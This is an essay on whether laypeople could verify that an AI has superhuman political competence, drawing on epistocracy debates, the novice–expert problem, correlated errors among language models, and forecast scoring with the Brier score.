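# Whether superhuman AI competence on political questions can be demonstrated to laypeople

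## What the claim is and what a demonstration would have to do

Governments rely on people who know more than the public does. Central bankers set interest rates, and epidemiologists advise on vaccines. Plato thought that those who know best should also rule, an arrangement that the philosopher David Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, calls *epistocracy*. For most of its history the idea concerned a human elite, but some people now consider giving that role to AI. In a 2021 survey by researchers at IE University, 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with artificial intelligence, as did 40% of Americans and more than 75% of Chinese respondents. The survey is old by the standards of the field, and few respondents can have had today's systems in mind. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, reports these figures and imagines an "algocrat", a machine that has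 read everything humans have digitised and governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. Lechterman writes that there would be no doubt about the algocrat's intellectual superiority. An author can stipulate this in a thought experiment, but somebody would have to establish it for a real system.

Suppose an AI system judged political questions better than any human. Could people who lack that competence have good grounds to believe that it does? A *layperson*, or novice, is someone who cannot assess claims in a field from their own knowledge of it. A heart surgeon is a layperson about monetary policy, and if the system judges political questions better than every human, then everyone is to some degree a layperson about them. Philosophers call the question of how a layperson can have good reason to trust one claimed expert over another the *novice–expert problem*. People solve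 it tolerably well with dentists and plumbers. Politics may be harder, partly because "political questions" are of several different kinds.

### One proposal, four kinds of question

Take a proposal to raise the minimum wage. Someone who wants good judgement about it might ask any of the following.

- Will the legislature pass the rise before the end of next year? This is an *event question*, one about whether something will happen, which anyone can settle later by looking.
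- If the rise passes, will unemployment among workers without a high-school diploma stand above 8% two years afterwards? This is a *conditional question*. Nobody can score an answer to it unless the condition comes true; if the bill dies in committee, the forecast dies with it.
- How many low-paid workers would lose or fail to find a job because of the rise, compared with leaving the wage where it is? This is a *causal question*, and government budget offices publish estimates that try to answer it.
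- Is the rise worth it, if some workers earn more and others end up without work? This is an *evaluative question*, about what is good, fair or worth its cost, and no observed outcome settles it by itself.

The conditional question is different from the causal question, though they look alike. Suppose the bill passes during a boom and unemployment in the group falls to 5%. A forecaster who gave a low probability to "above 8%" did well, but the wage rise may still have reduced employment, since unemployment might have fallen to 4% without it. Legislatures may also be more willing to raise wages when times are good, in which case the bill's passage is a sign of low unemployment but not a cause of it. Answering the causal question requires knowing what would have happened if the bill had failed, which nobody can observe.

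Economists who disagree about a policy's effects can still have views on whether it is desirable. The Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets, which polls leading academic economists, asked its panel two questions about a federal minimum wage of $9 an hour. The panel split almost evenly on whether this would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find employment, with 34% agreeing, 32% disagreeing and 24% uncertain. But 47% agreed, and only 11% disagreed, that the costs were small enough compared with the benefits to workers who can find jobs to make the policy desirable. Some of those who expected job losses, or could not rule them out, must therefore have favoured the rise anyway. Austan Goolsbee commented on the second question, "Depends what your social welfare function looks like", meaning the formula for weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Robert Hall objected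 that the gains would go to somewhat more skilled workers at the expense of the least skilled. Several others pointed to a rival policy, a tax credit for low earners, which illustrates that whether a policy is desirable usually depends on what it is compared with.

"Superhuman political competence" could therefore mean at least three things. The most modest is that the system forecasts more accurately, giving better probabilities than any human on event questions and on conditional questions whose condition comes true. A stronger claim is that it has better causal knowledge, so that it can tell what a policy would change. The strongest is that it makes better choices all things considered, which also involves the evaluative questions. A system could easily meet one of these standards without meeting the next. It might predict roll-call votes very well from polls and party discipline while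 understanding nothing about labour markets. It might also understand labour markets perfectly but weigh the interests of the unemployed in a way that most people would find monstrous.

An adviser could be useful with only the modest kind. Ruling takes more, as the philosopher Daniel Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* (2016) illustrates with a medical emergency. A passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and a doctor who cannot perform the resuscitation directs somebody else through it. The doctor needs no special insight into whether one ought to save the passenger, since the orders bind only because the helper already has a duty to try. Laws are different. A government tells parents to send their children to school whether or not they care about the children's prospects, and punishes them if they don't. Issuing such final orders well requires judging how all the competing considerations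 balance.

The strongest kind of competence may also be unattainable. Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often concern complex issues on which sufficiently robust expertise is not available. This may be due to the limits of human experts, which a better reasoner could overcome, or to the nature of the issues themselves. We can still assume that the system is competent and ask how far it could demonstrate this.

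### Having competence, showing it, and being believed

Competence is a matter of reliability. An expert in Viehoff's sense judges a subject more reliably than others do, whether or not the others recognise it. Estlund makes a similar point in the chapter *Truth and Despotism* of his book. He argues that the claim that some people know better than others what ought to be done does not imply that any two people would agree on who they are.

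*Demonstrating* competence means producing evidence that a layperson can check and that would look different if the competence were absent. Evidence E supports the claim of competence C only to the extent that E is more likely if C is true than if C is false, so that the ratio P(E | C) / P(E | not C) exceeds 1. A company's announcement that its model has remarkable political judgement has a ratio not far above 1, because companies would make such announcements either way. A run of correct predictions is stronger evidence. Someone flipping a coin would get ten even-odds yes-or-no questions right about once in a thousand attempts, so a perfect ten is decent evidence of something other than luck, provided that nobody picked the ten questions after the answers were known.

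Persuasion is a separate matter, because it can occur without demonstration or fail despite it. *The Problem of Political Credibility* (Williams, 2022) draws a related distinction using the example of a defendant in court, who may be reasonably confident of their own innocence but unable to convince the jury, or may convince the jury without being confident themselves. An articulate machine could persuade people to trust it with no record at all, and the public may see excellent evidence and remain unconvinced, so we can't judge the evidence by whether people are persuaded.

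### Why it matters whether competence can be shown

Authority is the moral power to require people to do things by telling them to. Demonstrating an AI system's superior competence would not settle whether such competence gives it (or anyone) a right to rule. But philosophers who have worked on that question have given reasons why undemonstrated competence counts for so little politically, and those reasons help show what a demonstration has to achieve.

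Estlund breaks the case for epistocracy into three tenets: there are true standards for judging political decisions, a relatively small number of people know those standards better than others do, and their knowledge warrants their authority over others. He grants the first two and rejects the third. He calls the direct inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Under the acceptability requirement he proposes instead, nobody has legitimate coercive power over another person without a justification that all *qualified* points of view could accept. He leaves the boundary of "qualified" largely open, but it excludes crazy and vicious views, such as the belief that one's race has a right to rule others, and includes many views that are merely wrong.

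Estlund's discussion of economists in *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) shows how high a bar this sets. Economists may know best, but a citizen could still suspect that highly educated people share some other trait, one researchers have not yet thought to control for, that distorts their moral judgment more than education improves it. Estlund claims only that a reasonable person could have this suspicion, not that it is correct or even that there is strong reason for it. He thinks that is enough to stop the economists' expertise from justifying their rule. Critics, including Lippert-Rasmussen in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), have challenged this argument, and one can fairly ask whether there is a principled way to decide which views count as qualified.

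Viehoff reaches a similar conclusion without any such line. On his account, the best argument for obeying an expert is that it compensates for one's own unreliability, which it can do only if one is better at identifying the expert than at identifying the right thing to do. Suppose a citizen judging alone is right 60 times in 100, and two advisers who both claim expertise are right 90 and 30 times in 100. If the citizen cannot tell them apart and chooses by tossing a coin, the expected score is the average of 90 and 30, which is 60, no better than judging alone. Viehoff adds that for political authority most members of the community must be able to pick out the *same* expert, so evidence that only a few specialists could appreciate would not be enough.

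Viehoff thinks that following an adviser out of habit breaks down in politics, even though children benefit from obeying their parents without checking their credentials. If people defer to whoever bears some outward mark of authority, those who want power have a strong incentive to acquire the mark without the expertise, and the people deferring can't tell when that has happened. With an AI system, the mark might be a brand name or an official certification. This risk seems to me the most practical reason to want a demonstration, since it applies whether the AI advises or rules.

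In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by an AI that is likelier to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively. Some philosophers, for example, value democracy because unequal power marks some people as the superiors of others. Lechterman suggests why this objection might not apply to a machine, which does not live among us as a member of society and collect privileges. Donahue still opposes AI rule because it would leave a people too little opportunity to build a record of moral achievement together, an objection that would hold however good the machine was. The worry about reasonable doubt presumably applies to a machine too, since citizens who can reasonably suspect economists of a hidden bias can suspect a machine of one until someone gives them grounds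 not to.

Estlund has since put more weight on the size of the gap in competence. In a draft paper, *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019), he observes that most people accept interference with children's choices because children fall below some threshold of competence and adults would avoid serious mistakes on their behalf. He asks why a large enough gap between voters and some wiser ruler should not justify interference in the same way. He thinks democrats owe an answer, but he does not claim that they lack one. A superhuman AI system would make the need for an answer greater, if anyone could tell that it was superhuman.

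### The argument for demonstrability

The case that laypeople could tell runs as follows.

1. There is a test whose results laypeople can check.
2. Passing the test cannot be faked.
3. The test covers the questions that politics contests, or skill at the test carries over to them.
4. Laypeople who see the result have good reason to accept it.

Therefore, superior political competence can be demonstrated to laypeople.

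Premise 1 requires laypeople to have access to a *track record*, the full list of a source's past answers and how each turned out. They do not have to follow the system's reasoning. People who could never forecast an election can still read who won. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that Joseph Raz's theory of authority, on which an authority earns its standing by helping people do what they already have reason to do, relies on the same ability to assess performance from outside. Rost argues that a radical gap in capability threatens this ability. The threat is greater for some questions than for others, though, and it is not hard to find out whether the wage bill passed, however clever the forecaster is.

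Premise 2 is too strong if read literally, since a determined enough cheat can fake nearly anything. The sensible reading is that competence must be a much more likely explanation of the result than cheating, luck or selective reporting. How much more likely depends partly on who runs the test and what they would gain from a pass.

Most of the difficulty is in premise 3, as the minimum wage debate illustrates. Laypeople can most easily check a test on event questions, such as whether a minimum wage bill will pass. But the parties to the dispute mostly disagree about what the bill would do to jobs and whether that would be worth it. The argument therefore needs either a test on causal and evaluative questions that laypeople can check, or a reason to think that skill at forecasting events carries over to those questions. It may carry over to causal questions but not to evaluative ones, so the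 conclusion could be true of one kind of competence and false of another.

Premise 4 concerns what laypeople have reason to believe, so public rejection of the evidence refutes the premise if people have good reasons for it, but not if they act out of spite. Very few citizens would themselves check ten thousand forecasts against the newspapers. Most would hear that an institute had done so and would have to decide whether to trust it, so they would face the novice–expert problem again, with the institute as the expert.

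## How non-experts can judge who the experts are

In Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. Anyone able to check the doctor's claims against the medical facts would hardly need the doctor. The philosopher John Hardwig revived the problem in papers published in 1985 and 1991. He held that laypeople can gain knowledge from experts, but that their trust is blind because they do not have the expert's reasons and could not assess them, which would make a patient's choice of a good doctor a matter of luck.

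Most later work starts from the reply by Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*. Goldman grants that laypeople usually lack the expert's reasons for a conclusion. But they may have other reasons, for thinking that the expert's reasons are good. A juror who did not see the crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has decent eyesight. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could do similar work when two supposed experts disagree:

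- the arguments each of them gives, and how each copes with the other's;
- the agreement of other experts with one side or the other;
- appraisals by people who assess experts, including degrees and other credentials;
- the interests and biases of each expert;
- their track records.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these, but it is unclear how a layperson could use them. He calls a statement *esoteric* for people who cannot tell from their own knowledge whether it is true, and *exoteric* for people who can. If an expert's past answers are all esoteric, a layperson cannot check them any more than the new one. Goldman's solution is that the same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. For example, in 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will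 be able to check by looking at the sky. If someone's statements of this sort keep turning out right, laypeople can infer that this person has some special information or method, without knowing what it is.

The same goes for repairs. The owner of a broken air conditioner doesn't know how to fix it but can feel whether the room gets cold. Goldman adds that many such questions have a huge number of possible answers, so a lucky guess is unlikely. A doctor, for example, picks one medicine out of tens of thousands. But a guesser gets many yes-or-no questions about politics right, so a political forecaster needs a longer record to stand out.

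Once laypeople have verified a few experts in this way, they can reasonably extend some trust to the people those experts train or vouch for. But Goldman calls his conclusion mixed. A juror cannot leave the courtroom to research the past testimony of two rival witnesses, and in some subjects, which philosophers call cognitive islands, hardly any statement ever becomes one that laypeople can check for themselves.

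### When a second opinion adds nothing

Goldman shows that counting how many experts agree can badly mislead, though it looks like the easiest evidence to use. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever the guru believes, the followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement adds no evidence that the guru is right.

His argument uses the likelihood ratio, the same measure of evidence as before, now applied to what an adviser claims. Suppose adviser X states that a bill will pass. When a second adviser, Y, concurs, the ratio for the two opinions together is

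When one expert makes a claim and a second agrees, the strength of their combined testimony as evidence for the claim is the product of two ratios. The first is the probability that the first expert would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. The second is the probability that the second expert, given what the first has said, would agree if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would agree if it were false. The second expert's agreement therefore adds support only if they are more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false.

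Y's agreement adds something only if the second fraction is above 1, meaning Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. If a bill has a 50% chance of passing, and X predicts passage 80% of the time when a bill is going to pass and 20% of the time when it isn't, then X's prediction of passage has a ratio of 4 (80% divided by 20%). That prediction alone raises the probability to 80%. How much Y's agreement adds depends on what kind of adviser Y is.

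| Second adviser | Agrees with X when X is right | Agrees with X when X is wrong | Ratio added | Probability that the bill passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and equally good | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |
| Partly independent | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Agrees at random | 40% | 40% | 1 | 80% |
| Blind follower | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |

The partly independent adviser could be someone who hears X's reasons, tries hard to find fault with them and fails. The third row shows that Y's agreement can be worthless even if Y is not a follower.

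The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence either way, we may assume that experts' opinions are independent of one another. Goldman rejected this because people who work in the same field have very often learned from the same people. By that reasoning, a small group of independent experts can outweigh a large group that takes its views from a few leaders.

### How far AI models share their mistakes

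Someone who doubts one AI system could put the same question to systems from several companies, but their agreement may not be independent confirmation. Developers train their models on much of the same internet text, often with similar methods, so the models resemble Goldman's experts who learned from the same third parties. Researchers have measured how much this matters by looking at what happens when models are wrong.

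Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although nobody has publicly reported a connection between the two.

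These models are old now, but newer results are no more reassuring. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on Colombian law and found that those that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a layperson would have had no way of knowing which model that was.

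Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel carries about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise the figure above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time (odds of about 10 to 1), whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time (about 10,000 to 1).

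Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, and people often disagree about these sentences. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be cases where the models were right and most annotators were wrong. This problem is minor for the models Kohli tested but would be serious for a system that judges better than people do.

Some wrong answers are also tempting enough to attract even models with nothing in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to remove this effect. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and estimated how often each pair's errors should coincide, given how often each model errs and how strongly each question's wrong answers attract the other models. On a scale where 0 is that expected level and 1 is the maximum, pairs whose writing had the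 most similar patterns averaged 0.167 and the least similar pairs 0.086. So the errors of particular pairs coincide only modestly more than expected. But a layperson who relies on agreement will still be misled if every model gives the same tempting wrong answer, whatever the reason.

Forecasts are closer to politics than these tests are. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. The figure probably exaggerates the problem, because Spiro defines an error as the stated probability minus the outcome, so two forecasters who independently answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. Still, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) also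 found tightly correlated forecasts among the strongest general-purpose models. It found some useful variety too, since the best strategy with five forecasts per question was to divide them among four models. For AI judges, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the most informative panels combined leading models with ones whose weights are public. A second AI opinion therefore adds some evidence, but much less than a second opinion from an unconnected source, and a fifth adds very little.

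### The five sources applied to an AI system

Agreement has another weakness as evidence of *superhuman* competence. A system that judges better than everyone else will show it on the questions where it disagrees with them, and a count of opinions on those questions will go against it.

Appraisals run into the same trouble if the appraiser relies on its own opinions. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models and found that each grader underrated the ones more accurate than itself, because when it was mistaken itself, it marked correct answers as wrong. Political scientists grading a superhuman adviser by their own views would presumably underrate it too. Academic credentials have the same limit, since Goldman takes them to certify that a trainee has mastered the methods and facts that the certifiers consider fundamental. Eder and Brössel, in *Experts*, object that the highest credentials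 go to people who have changed other experts' minds with new evidence or arguments. An AI system could earn that kind of recognition. But the most useful certificate would summarize a track record, and would come from a body that checked the system's answers against what happened. A layperson would then want to know who runs the body and who pays for it.

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing to find out about them. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI system has no salary or career to protect, but its owner wants to sell it and may have a great deal at stake in the laws on which it gives advice, such as those on copyright, energy or AI. Laypeople can look up who owns a system and who paid for its evaluation.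 This helps them discount suspect claims, but it cannot establish competence, because a disinterested source may still be ignorant. Nor does it help them choose between rival systems whose owners have the same interests.

Arguments probably lose the most value as evidence of expertise when the expert is a machine. Goldman thinks laypeople can sometimes learn from a debate they cannot follow in detail. If one side answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first side probably knows more. He considers quick, smooth replies a much weaker sign, since well-coached witnesses give them too. Grundmann, in *Experts*, doubts that either sign carries much weight, because a quack may perform as well as a real expert. Language models write fluent replies within seconds on any subject, including those they get wrong, so they are about as likely to be fluent without competence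 as with it. Experiments are needed to find out whether laypeople would learn more from a formal debate between two systems.

Of the ways non-experts can judge experts, checking track records carries over best to AI systems. Laypeople may be unable to assess the prediction "The bill will pass by the end of December" in advance, but they can check it in January, whether it came from a person or an AI system. An AI system can also build a record faster than a person, by answering thousands of questions at once. However, Eder and Brössel point out that a record should include only what someone achieved independently, since nobody can inherit Einstein's record by adopting his beliefs. A system that repeats betting odds may be a useful source, but its record is really the bettors' and gives no reason to think that the system is better than they are. Developers also keep replacing their models.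 An old version's record is a reason to expect competence from the new one, somewhat as a proven expert's record is for a trainee, but the new version still has to be tested for itself.

### Does it take expertise to recognise expertise?

Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman's criteria are appropriate signs of expertise but denies that laypeople can use them to correct misplaced trust. He argues that in the disputes that matter, each sign appears on both sides, and only an expert can tell when it is genuine.

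Credentials can mislead laypeople. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of the campaigners whom historians call "merchants of doubt", who set out to discredit findings such as those of climate science. Agreement among experts can also be hard for laypeople to assess. Climate sceptics can admit that most climate scientists disagree with them and blame groupthink. To answer them, a layperson would have to know how far scientists in that field *ought* to rely on one another. Some reliance is healthy, as when a biologist with no special knowledge of evolutionary theory takes it for granted, and the right amount differs between fields.

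Levy thinks track records fail in a similar way, because people dispute what counts as success. Lockdowns during the COVID pandemic probably prevented many deaths, but they also slowed the economy and isolated people, and the size of each effect is hard to establish even in retrospect. Researchers still disagree about how the 2008 recession affected mortality. One study attributed more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in wealthy countries to it, while other evidence suggests that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. Levy doubts that laypeople can judge anyone's predictions when specialists cannot agree on how many people died.

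He compares the layperson who tries to settle such matters with an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who passes judgement in somebody else's field. In his account, people in practice extend the trust they already have. Those who trust well-known universities come to trust the professors who work there, and the same happens with people who trust other institutions. Someone who starts by trusting the wrong institutions can therefore apply all five criteria conscientiously and still go on trusting them.

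Elizabeth Anderson defended the opposite view in 2011. As Levy describes it, she holds that citizens can judge the scientists even if they cannot judge the science. Eder and Brössel summarise her hierarchy of expertise as running from laypeople through holders of science degrees to leaders in the field who have won major prizes. She thinks a simple web search is enough to place someone in it. Grundmann notes that she also lists warning signs, such as a history of fraud, misrepresenting opponents, picking only favourable evidence and evading peer review. She thinks ordinary people can already use these criteria but that political division makes them less inclined to, so she recommends more dialogue between the parties.

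Anderson seems right about crude cases, where nearly all the specialists are on one side and someone with something to sell is on the other. Levy is more convincing about sophisticated imitators. Neither was writing about machines, which have no obvious place in a hierarchy of degrees and prizes. Levy's objection to track records applies to AI too, but mainly on causal questions, such as what effect a lockdown or a recession had. It is much easier to check whether a bill passed. Levy concedes that some track records are easy to judge, but replies that disputes about them don't last, because if the criterion were useful, people would already have used it. This reply seems to have less force against a new claimant such as an AI, since people have not yet had the chance to use its record.

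Levy is still right that the layperson has to trust someone, if only the newspaper that reports the vote and the institute that collected the predictions. But this is a problem only if the doubters distrust those sources too. A test of an AI system can start from reports that its supporters and opponents both accept, which is about as much as anyone can ask of evidence in public life. Levy's own remedy is similar. When cities grew and buyers no longer knew the sellers personally, governments and trade associations developed ways to vouch for goods and for people's credit. He thinks we need similar institutions to make the outward signs of trustworthiness match actual reliability.

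### A public record can hide the experts

Huang's *Track Records* shows with a computer simulation that track records may not be enough, even when everyone can see everyone's record and nobody disputes it. In the simulation, a group of scientists tries to find out how often a coin lands heads. They consider six possibilities, from never to always in steps of 20 percentage points. In each round, every scientist does the following.

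1. The scientist tosses the coin once and revises their beliefs in light of the result. The revision contains random mistakes, which are larger for some scientists than for others, so that some are better at the job.
2. The scientist looks at how accurately everyone has predicted past tosses, measured with a version of the Brier score (which penalises the squared gap between a prediction and the outcome), and chooses the top performers as informants. The pickiest listen only to the top 5%, and the most open-minded to the whole top half.
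3. The scientist mixes their own conclusion with the average opinion of the informants. Some rely almost wholly on themselves and others almost wholly on the informants.

Huang compared this with a baseline in which the scientists ranked one another the same way but based their beliefs only on their own tosses. Each version ran 600 times for 100 rounds. In the baseline, the scientists with the highest standing soon tended to be those with the most accurate beliefs. When the scientists also listened to the top performers, the group's beliefs were less accurate on average, and high standing was a much poorer guide to who was right.

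After a handful of tosses, some of the scientists with the best records have just been lucky. Because the records are public, everyone starts listening to them at once, and their mistakes spread through the group. By the time the records are long enough to be informative, the scientists hold such similar beliefs that the records hardly distinguish them. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and one scientist predicts 70% while another predicts 72%. Their expected squared errors are 0.2100 and 0.2104. With a gap that small, it would take around 8,000 tosses to tell with reasonable confidence which scientist was better.

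Huang tried two remedies. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited until round 51 before listening to anyone, and a little when half of them chose informants at random, so that a few leaders no longer dominated. Neither remedy is easy to arrange in real life, since decisions often cannot wait and nobody wants to be the one who consults poor performers. In a similar model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, unreliable members learned to consult reliable ones. Huang thinks the results differ partly because agents in that model learn more slowly and see only the results of the peers they consult, so the group does not rush to the same few leaders.

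Huang's model includes no laypeople, and it does not show that a long record from an outside candidate would mislead them. Its baseline is encouraging, because records did identify the best scientists as long as the scientists worked separately. But AI systems and human forecasters can read one another's published predictions, and if they do, their records will become more alike. A fair comparison would collect each contestant's answer before that contestant could see the others'. It would also have to run for a long time, since an AI system that becomes famous after a few striking successes may owe its record to luck, as the early leaders in Huang's model did.

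### Can a machine be an authority?

Some philosophers doubt that AI systems can be called experts at all. On one family of views, an authority on a subject must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them, and it is unclear whether AI systems meet these conditions. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison with human experts against a recent critic, Boisseau. They say the comparison was meant only to show that an AI system could be a source of authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert. They also suggest that AI is a new kind of case, in which something can be a scientific instrument and an expert at once. This seems a helpful way to think about testing. We can check a thermometer against water at a known temperature without asking whether it has beliefs, and we can likewise check an AI system's predictions against what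 happens, whatever is going on inside it.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers what people should do once they have found a reliable system. He adopts a definition on which an epistemic authority must be in a much better position than the person who consults it and be correctly recognised as such, so a superhuman system that nobody could identify would not yet be an authority for anyone. One view, *preemptionism*, is that the authority's answer should replace the person's own reasons. A simple example supports this view. Suppose a citizen is right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions and an adviser is right on 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 42 questions, and the adviser will be right on about 36 of those, so a citizen who overrules the adviser on a hunch will usually be wrong.

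Lange nevertheless rejects preemptionism for AI. Users may assume that a system with impressive statistics has already considered everything they know, and the system may show none of the hesitation or incoherence that reveals when a human expert is struggling. He proposes that people should treat its answers as weighty evidence to combine with their own. On his account, they would defer by default, except when the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable, when it shows signs of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the user has information that the system plausibly did not consider. Lange thinks few current systems meet the conditions for such deference. Those that come closest do narrow jobs, such as reading medical images, under clinical testing and expert supervision.

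For most users this will feel much like preemptionism with exceptions, some of which are hard to apply. Users trying to identify a comparably reliable authority face the novice–expert problem again. The condition about domains is easier to apply and matters most in politics. If a system had predicted a thousand legislative votes with great accuracy, its record would justify deferring to it on whether a minimum wage bill will pass. Under Lange's rule, that record alone would not justify deferring to it on how many jobs the bill would eliminate, or on whether the higher wages would be worth the lost jobs.

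## Scoring forecasts, and how predictable politics is

Checking whether a bill passed is easy. Judging someone who gave it a 70% chance is harder, since the forecast allowed for either result. Researchers get round this by scoring many forecasts together, usually with the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared gap between the stated probability f and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

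(f − x)²

A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Perfect foresight would score 0, and anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% to everything.

Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes that a bill has probability p of passing but announces f. The score that this forecaster should expect is

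p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecast f doesn't affect p(1 − p), and (f − p)² is smallest when f equals p, so an honest forecast has the lowest expected penalty. If p is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest forecast and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%. Without the squaring, forecasters would have an incentive to exaggerate. If the penalty were just the size of the gap between forecast and outcome, it would average 0.42 for the honest forecast and 0.30 for the forecast of 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if honest forecasts get the best expected score under it. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, and the penalty is infinite for a forecast of 0% if the event happens.

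A good Brier score takes more than *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Imagine 100 bills, of which 50 pass. Ann says 50% for every bill. Bob says 90% for 50 of them, of which 45 pass, and 10% for the other 50, of which 5 pass. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Bob can tell the likely bills from the unlikely ones, an ability called *resolution*. The Brier score combines the two:

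Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the questions and equals b(1 − b), where b is the share of events that happen. Here it is 0.25. Resolution is the average squared distance between b and the frequencies within the forecaster's own groups, which is 0 for Ann and 0.16 for Bob. So Ann scores 0.25 and Bob 0.09. Calibration alone is weak evidence of competence. Ann needed to know only how often bills pass, and some forecasters can even achieve calibration artificially.

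A forecaster's score means little unless it is compared with the scores of others who answered the same questions, because the uncertainty term varies with the questions. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, notes that even a 100% hit rate is unimpressive if the questions are like whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, contrasts asking whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month with asking whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. A poor forecaster who answers only easy questions like the first can outscore a good one who answers hard questions like the second. The forecasts must also be made at the same time, because most questions get easier as the deadline approaches.

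### Why a large advantage can look small

If a bill's true chance of passing is 70%, a perfect forecaster, who knows that chance exactly, has an expected score of 0.21, the best possible. A rival who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. The error of ten percentage points worsens the rival's expected score by only 0.01, though it could matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to build a factory.

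Luck easily hides a gap of that size. When the bill passes, the perfect forecaster beats the rival by 0.07. When it fails, the rival wins by 0.13, so the better forecaster loses on three questions in ten. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.09 per question, or roughly 0.1. Over n independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.1/√n, and by the usual convention researchers call it statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a gap of 0.01 this requires

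n = (1.96 × 0.1 / 0.01)² ≈ 385 questions

Even then, the test would fail to detect the gap about half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below 0.01 as above it. Detecting it four times in five would take about 785 questions. The number needed is actually higher, because political questions are rarely independent, and a single surprising election may decide twenty of them.

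Most contests are much smaller. The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, has about 50 questions, enough to detect a gap of around 0.03 under the same assumptions. Small contests can leave even a consistent lead in doubt. In Metaculus's quarterly matches between professional forecasters and bots, the professionals led in all four quarters listed in *AI forecasting in 2026*, but their lead in one was not statistically significant.

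So an adviser with much better judgement than its rivals may score only slightly better, and may need years to show that the difference isn't luck. It would need less time if the rivals had all missed something important. Suppose everyone else gives each of a large group of bills a 70% chance of passing, but the adviser can tell that three quarters of them have a 90% chance and the rest only 10%. The adviser's expected score is then 0.09 against the others' 0.21, and a few dozen questions would probably be enough to show that its forecasts are better. How quickly a superhuman forecaster could prove itself therefore depends on how much the best human forecasters are missing.

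### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions in the 1980s, after noticing that eminent analysts disagreed about something as basic as how the Cold War was going. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). By 2003 he had followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for almost 20 years. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* counts more than 82,000 predictions, while the Long Now Foundation (2007) counts only 28,000, probably because experts rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes for each question and the larger figure counts each rating separately. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives examples such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between.

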